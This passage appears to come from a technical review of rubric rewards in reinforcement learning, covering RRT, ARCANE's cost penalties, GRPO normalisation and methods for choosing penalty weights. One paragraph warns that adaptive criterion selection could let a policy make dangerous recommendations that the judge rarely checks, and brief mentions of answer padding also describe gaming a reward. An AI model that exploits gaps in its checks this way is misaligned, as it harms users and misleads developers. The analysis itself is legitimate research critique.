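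With the logistic curve, which is common in item response theory, difficulty can't change the order of answers. The researchers chose the normal curve partly because it allows this. The normal curve predicted verdicts only slightly better than the logistic one (87.1% against 86.3%, where 50% is chance), so the evidence for its way of breaking ties is weak.

A network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text, and training updates it after every policy step. Its predicted difficulties correlate only moderately with the actual ones (0.38 to 0.48). To recompute a reward, a person needs the predicted a and b as well as the rubric and the verdicts, and can no longer just add up points.

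With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, RRT's average share of criteria met across four datasets was 1.7 points higher than that of GRPO with a weighted sum. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from one training run. RRT's answers were shorter in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, which is encouraging given the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. But the main test counts criteria met, so it doesn't measure whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics omit.

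### Judging half the criteria

The same model can show which criteria are worth judging. In a typical group, 52–80% of criteria get the same verdict for every answer, and judging them reveals little about which answer is better. RRT measures the expected value of a verdict by its Fisher information:

I = a²φ(u)² / [P(1 − P)], with u = a(z − b)

where φ is the normal density. The value is highest when an answer has an even chance of passing. For an answer of quality 0, the density criterion has an information value of 0.64 and the lattice criterion 0.13, so the density criterion comes first. RRT adds up the values over all the answers in a group, has the judge check the criterion with the highest total, re-estimates the answers' quality, and repeats until it has used its budget.

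With half the criteria judged, this method kept the average score within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging, which scored 73.4%. Judge requests fell by 49% on medical and science prompts, and a training step took 24–29% less time. Preparing the network took one to eight GPU hours per dataset.

The comparison slightly favors the method that uses half the verdicts, because that method also has a better scoring rule than the one that uses all of them. RRT with full judging and the same network scored 74.6%, so halving the verdicts lowered the score by about 1.2 points. With half the criteria chosen at random, RRT scored about 73.0%, so choosing them carefully added less than half a point. Much of the saving would have been available without careful selection.

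Adaptive selection could also give the policy a new way to exploit the rubric, a risk that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* doesn't test. The half-budget runs used a network that was frozen during training. If it predicts that nearly every answer will avoid a dangerous recommendation, the judge will rarely check that criterion, and a policy that starts making such recommendations may lose no reward for them.

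## How penalty weights are chosen

Judging only half the criteria saves money once a rubric exists, but developers can also train the rubric writer to produce cheaper rubrics by subtracting a cost from its reward. The penalty weight λ sets how much quality must improve to justify one more unit of cost. Somebody has to pick this number. Preference data can't supply it the way rankings supplied Gaebler and colleagues' criterion weights, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much a judge call or a minute of somebody's time is worth. ARCANE, whose manager questions a stakeholder and then writes a rubric, has two such weights, and both are harder to interpret than they look.

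### ARCANE's two costs

The first cost covers the stakeholder's effort. The simulated stakeholder classifies each of the manager's questions as easy, medium or hard, and the formula in *ARCANE* combines the counts:

C_clarify = log(1 + 0.1 × easy + 0.5 × medium + hard) / log 16

The penalty is 0.25 for one hard question and 1 for fifteen. Because it is logarithmic, each further question adds less, and the eleventh adds only 0.03. Masters and colleagues wanted to model each added question as less of a burden than the last, though a real person may well find each one more of a burden.

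The second cost covers checking the rubric:

C_compute = log(1 + 0.3 × dollars + 0.7 × seconds) / log(1 + α)

The paper gives time a larger weight (0.7) than money (0.3) to encourage rubrics whose criteria can run in parallel. But the formula adds dollars to seconds, so one second counts as much as $2.33. If the checks for a rubric take 30 seconds and cost 10 cents, time contributes 21 to the sum and money contributes 0.03, a ratio of 700 to 1. A manager could double the number of judge calls and hardly change the combined cost, as long as the calls all ran at once. The paper gives no value for α, so readers can't calculate the combined cost.

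Training multiplies the clarification cost by 0.05 and the compute cost by 0.01. According to Masters and colleagues, one clarification then reduces the reward by roughly 18%, five by 42% and ten by 60%. The formula gives something quite different:

| Questions | Cost if medium | Cost if hard | Hard cost × 0.05 | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.250 | 0.0125 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.646 | 0.032 | 42% |
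| 10 | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.043 | 60% |

The stated percentages are close to the penalties for medium questions before multiplication by λ (0.05). After multiplication, one hard question could reduce the reward by 18% only if the output's utility were about 0.07. Single outputs under the trained manager's rubrics had an average utility of 0.62, and at that level a hard question reduces the reward by 2%. Either the percentages describe the unweighted penalty or the training used a much larger λ than the paper reports.

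Masters and colleagues tried clarification weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and compute weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They used the middle value from each list. They report that both sweeps gave monotonic trade-offs between utility and compute burden, but they publish no curve or scores. A monotonic trade-off means only that lowering the compute burden also lowers utility. It doesn't justify choosing the middle values, because that depends on how steep the curve is there. Other researchers could redo the sweeps, but changing one weight at a time would take nine runs. At 26 GPU hours per run, that is about 234 GPU hours, plus fees for the worker and the judge.

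The choice of the KL coefficient β is slightly better justified. They compared 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 in pilot runs and kept 0.05 because learning was most stable there. That is a sensible way to avoid a failed run, but a stable run doesn't necessarily produce the most faithful rubrics.

### Inside or outside the reward

The paper also describes the penalty in two incompatible ways. The pseudocode subtracts the weighted costs from each rubric's utility and then computes advantages from the results. In the written objective, the advantages depend only on utility, and the two costs appear at the end, beside the KL penalty, without any λ.

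Read literally, the second version does nothing. By the time of the update, a rubric's cost is a recorded number, like a bill that somebody has already paid. Adjusting the manager's weights can't change it, so subtracting it from the objective leaves the direction of the update exactly as it was. (The KL penalty does work in that position, because it depends on the manager's current probabilities.)

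The pseudocode is probably closer to what ran, since an appendix also describes the returns as utility minus λ times cost. DeepFlow Research's project page has no code for ARCANE to check this against.

### Costs that cancel and ties that amplify

Even inside the reward, a penalty goes through group normalisation, which has two effects on it.

GRPO and GSPO subtract the group's mean reward, which removes any term the whole group shares. In ARCANE's pseudocode, the four rubrics for a task share one conversation. If the penalty for that conversation is 0.0125, all four rewards and their mean fall by 0.0125, and the advantages don't change. A penalty of 5 would also cancel. The update covers only the tokens of the final rubrics, not the questions, so it doesn't train the manager to ask less.

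The penalty on asking questions can still affect ARCANE's replay of low-return episodes, because a long conversation lowers the mean return. The manager therefore gets extra practice at writing rubrics after long conversations, which is a strange result for such a penalty. The effect must be small, because at λ = 0.05 even fifteen hard questions lower the mean by only 0.05. The reported sweep of the clarification weight is therefore puzzling, because if training followed the pseudocode, changing that weight should have done very little and a steady trade-off would be surprising.

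A penalty has an effect only if it varies within the group. The manager could hold a separate conversation for each rubric and be trained on the questions too, but this would require four times as many conversations.

The compute cost does vary, because it belongs to each rubric. Here the trouble comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four rubrics cost 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and lead to equally good outputs. The rewards then differ only by λ times the differences in cost. The standard deviation is also proportional to λ, so λ drops out:

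Aᵢ = −λ(Cᵢ − mean(C)) / (λ × std(C)) = −(Cᵢ − mean(C)) / std(C)

The cheapest rubric gets an advantage of +1.34 whether λ is 0.01 or 10. Only λ = 0 switches the effect off. (Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation. With λ at 0.01 and a constant of 0.0001, the advantages shrink by 8%.)

Now suppose instead that the more expensive rubrics are also better, with utilities from 0.60 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05:

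| Cost | Advantage, equal utilities | Utility | Advantage, λ below 0.5 | Advantage, λ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.34 | 0.60 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| 0.3 | +0.45 | 0.65 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.70 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | −1.34 | 0.75 | +1.34 | −1.34 |

When λ is exactly 0.5, every reward is 0.50 and the group provides no training signal. Otherwise, it matters only whether λ is above or below 0.5. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.49 would change nothing in this group, but at 0.51 training would start to favour the worst rubric as strongly as it had favoured the best.

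Real groups are less regular. If returns diminish, for example with utilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.75 for the same four costs, the winner changes in steps as λ rises. The highest-cost rubric scores highest until λ reaches 0.1, the next until 0.4, the next until 1, and the lowest-cost rubric after that. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on how much computation to spend on each question, calls λ a unit price for this reason. When λ is 0.2, the last rubric's extra 0.1 of cost lowers the reward by 0.02, while its extra utility raises it by only 0.01.

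Normalisation, however, makes the effect of λ vary between groups. At ARCANE's λ of 0.01, a cost difference of 0.3 changes utility by 0.003, which is negligible in a group whose utilities range over 0.1 but decisive in a group that would otherwise tie. The lower-cost rubric should win a tie, but normalisation makes the push towards it as strong as the push towards a large gain in quality in another group. Exact ties are probably rare in ARCANE, where utility includes partial credit on about a dozen criteria. They would be common with an all-or-nothing reward like Rubric-ARM's. If that reward included a small cost per criterion, every group of six rubrics that all led to the correct verdict would train the writer only to reduce cost.

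### Free allowances and weights of one

Other developers mostly set fixed constants. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, train one model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics that score its answers. For each prompt it writes eight answers and four rubrics. A rubric earns up to 1 point for the share of its criteria that a frozen copy of the original model accepts as valid, up to 1 for criteria that separate the answers, and up to 1 for agreement with the other rubrics. Three penalties come off this total:

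- Count: nothing for up to 10 criteria, then 0.1 for each extra one, to a maximum of 1.
- Concentration: if more than 60% of the criteria carry the same number of points, a penalty that grows to 0.5 when all of them do. It applies to rubrics with at least three criteria and ignores plus and minus signs.
- Length: nothing for up to 4,096 tokens, then a steady rise to 1 at 8,192.

A rubric with 12 criteria, nine of them worth 5 points, is penalized 0.2 for its number of criteria and 0.19 for the concentration of its weights. A rubric with ten criteria and varied weights receives no penalty.

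The free allowance avoids some of ARCANE's trouble, because when all four rubrics stay within the limits, every penalty is zero and a tie can't create pressure for ever shorter rubrics. The concentration penalty is good for legibility, because a reader learns little about priorities from nearly equal weights, but it could also push the writer to invent differences between equally important criteria. The length limit of 4,096 tokens, around 3,000 words, is far too generous to help a reader.

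The main pressure towards short rubrics may come from a different part of the reward, the validity and separation scores. Both are shares, so a rubric with one safe criterion can get full marks, and adding more criteria can only lower its scores. Ten criteria with one reject, for example, get 0.9 for validity. The writer is also instructed to return an empty list when existing criteria already cover everything, but an empty list earns zero, so a writer that learned from the reward would nearly always propose something.

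Guan and colleagues trained each system with three random seeds, and EvoRubric beat the best comparable method by an average of 3.1 points with an 8B model and 2.1 with a 14B model. They removed the validity check, the memory of earlier criteria and other components one at a time, but never removed or varied the penalties. Their results therefore support the system as a whole but give little evidence for the specific settings of 10 criteria, 60% and 4,096 tokens. They also set the KL coefficient to zero. The validity check filters out bad criteria, which may work better than penalizing them. After four rounds of training on medical prompts, human annotators judged 5% of the stored criteria invalid, compared with 39% without the check.

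Lv and colleagues, who trained a rubric writer for research reports, also set the KL coefficient to zero and included no penalty for length or judging. Their two λs, both set to 1, instead weight the preference reward (+1 or −1) and the judge's rating of the rubric (0 to 4).

Under GRPO, the influence of each part depends on how much it varies within a group, so the rating doesn't necessarily count for more just because its range is twice as wide. If four of eight rubrics pick the preferred report, the preference reward has a standard deviation of 1. If their ratings all lie between 3.0 and 3.5, the rating's standard deviation is at most 0.25, so the preference reward dominates. When all eight rubrics pick the same report, right or wrong, the preference reward cancels and the rating determines the whole update at full strength for any positive λ, as a cost does in the tie effect.

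Adding the rating to the preference reward also increased accuracy slightly with a 14B rubric writer (by 0.5 points). Two small gains in the same direction are mildly encouraging, but no run shows whether a weight of 0.3 or 3 would have been better than 1.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, attribute the problem to the normalisation itself. Suppose a group has two outputs, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first output earns nothing, GRPO gives the two outputs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (with the sample standard deviation), whether the second earns one point or both.

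Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group first, then multiplies by the weights and adds:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. In the example, the second group now gets −1.41 and +1.41, and the first keeps −0.71 and +0.71.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The table applies all three methods to the four rubrics above, with λ = 0.05:

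| Method | Advantage of cheapest rubric, equal utilities | Same, utilities 0.60–0.75 | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then divide by the standard deviation | +1.34 | −1.34 | λ = 0.5 |
| Add, no division | +0.0075 | −0.0675 | λ = 0.5 |
| Normalise separately, then add | +0.067 | −1.27 | λ = 1 |

The last row omits the rescaling over the batch, which would multiply both of its advantages by the same factor if the two groups were in one batch. With either alternative, a small λ has a small effect in a tie, as a developer would expect.

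Separate normalisation has its own flaw when applied to costs. It divides them by their own standard deviation, so rubrics that cost 0.200 to 0.203 get the same cost advantages as rubrics that cost 0.2 to 0.5. The writer is then rewarded as strongly for a trivial saving as for a large one. The weight is no longer an exchange rate between cost and utility, which is why the reversal moves from 0.5 to 1. A cost that the whole group shares, like ARCANE's conversation, still cancels out. Separate normalisation suits a reward made of several scores on unrelated scales, with no exchange rate between them. *APE* (2026), on improving prompts for image models, accordingly uses GRPO for a single score and GDPO when a judge model scores several test points.

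Liu and colleagues found that their method consistently did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it gained up to 6.3 percentage points with a 1.5B model and 2.3 with a 4B one, while keeping more answers short. Over five runs on tool use, skipping the division matched the gains in correctness, but the model failed to learn the required format. None of the tasks involved writing rubrics, so these results are evidence about the optimiser rather than about rubric costs.

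Weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than another, and no normalisation fixes this. Liu and colleagues observed that the model then tends to pursue the easier goal whatever the weights. A rubric writer can always reduce cost by deleting a criterion, but finding criteria that match people's preferences is hard. Their remedy is to give the reward for the easy goal only if the reward for the hard one reaches a threshold.

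For a cost, this has to be a bonus for saving, because a penalty that applied only above the threshold would leave the rubrics below it unpenalized. Suppose a rubric must reach a utility of 0.70 to earn a bonus of 1 minus its cost. The four rubrics then score 0.60, 0.65, 1.30 and 1.25, so the lowest-cost rubric that reaches the threshold wins, whereas a plain penalty with λ = 1 would have chosen the worst of the four.

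### Budgets with adaptive multipliers

A developer may have no idea what λ should be but know that checking a rubric can take at most 30 seconds. Constrained optimisation starts from that limit. The aim becomes the highest utility for which the average cost stays within a budget B, and training adjusts λ along the way:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − B))

With a budget of 0.30, an average cost of 0.35 and a step size η of 1, the penalty weight λ rises from 0.05 to 0.10. When the average cost drops below the budget, λ falls again, and it reaches zero if the rubrics stay within budget without a penalty. The developer still has to choose η, and a large value can make the rubrics swing between too long and too short.

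*LACONIC* (2026) compares this adaptive approach with fixed weights for shortening a model's answers to mathematics problems, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. A fixed λ of 0.001 shortened the answers by only 1–3% compared with training without a penalty, and average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.8%. Larger fixed weights made the answers short but clearly less accurate. The adaptive λ gave better accuracy with much shorter answers. The result is sensitive to λ, but the sweep tested only three fixed values, the largest 50 times the smallest. A finer sweep might have found a fixed weight that did as well as the value the adaptive method settled on. The adaptive method's real benefit is that it finds that value in a single run.

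The multiplier is also informative after training. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions from a knowledge graph, sets separate budgets for graph size, steps and tokens. Under standard mathematical conditions, the final λ for each budget equals the accuracy gained by increasing that budget by one unit. A large neural network meets those conditions only roughly, but even a rough figure helps in deciding whether to increase a budget. Separate budgets would also have avoided the need to add dollars to seconds in ARCANE.

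Rubrics can average 30 seconds even if half take 5 seconds and half take 55. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore limits how often an agent exceeds its budget. Each possible budget has its own λ, which rises when the share of runs over budget is above a target and falls when it is below. When people have to wait for rubrics, a rule that at most 5% may take longer than 30 seconds is probably closer to what a developer wants than a limit on the average.

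Alternatively, the constraint can set a minimum for quality. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) requires performance to stay above a threshold while training shrinks the length allowed for each answer. For rubrics, this would mean finding the lowest-cost rubric that still agrees with, say, at least 65% of people's choices. This suits a developer who knows how faithful the rubric must be but not what that should cost.

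Adaptive multipliers don't combine easily with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all the responses in a group tie on the rest of the reward, the division cancels λ, so a value of 0.001 has the same effect as a value of 1 and adapting it achieves nothing. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* drops the division because it changes the direction of the update that the constraint calls for. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on restoring disordered speech, keeps the division but normalises the reward and the constraint separately before applying λ, and argues that the result approximates the right direction. The argument for dropping the division is clearer where cost has a meaningful unit, such as seconds, because separate normalisation discards the unit. However, Liu and colleagues' failed format reward suggests that dropping the division may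 slow learning of other parts of the reward.

### Choosing from a trade-off curve

Whichever form the penalty takes, a developer can choose its strength, λ, by measuring the trade-off directly. Before seeing any results, the developer writes down a limit on cost in checkable units, such as judge calls per output. They then train a rubric writer at λ = 0 and at several positive values, each about three to ten times the last. The typical spread of utility in a group divided by the spread of cost roughly indicates the range to try, because a λ near that ratio gives utility and cost about equal influence.

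All the resulting rubrics should then score the same held-out pairs of outputs, which ARCANE's didn't. The results might look like these invented ones:

| λ | Judge calls per output | Agreement with held-out choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 67.0% |
| 0.01 | 17 | 67.2% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 66.4% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 64.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 58.0% |

A developer with a budget of 12 calls would choose λ = 0.1. With no fixed budget, a value between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable, because going from 18 calls to 12 lowers agreement by 0.6 points, while going from 8 to 3 lowers it by nearly 7. A run at λ = 0 is essential to see what the penalty took away. Fewer judge calls don't necessarily make a rubric more legible, so a developer who cares about readers should also plot the number of words, or the time people need to find a planted error.

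Detecting small differences on such a curve takes a lot of data. If two rubrics disagree on 10% of pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points on a test set of about 570 pairs, roughly the size that Lv and colleagues used. Reducing it to half a point takes 4,000 pairs. Repeating each run with a different random seed matters at least as much, since one lucky run can put a bump in the curve. The chosen rubric writer should then be tested on new pairs, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.
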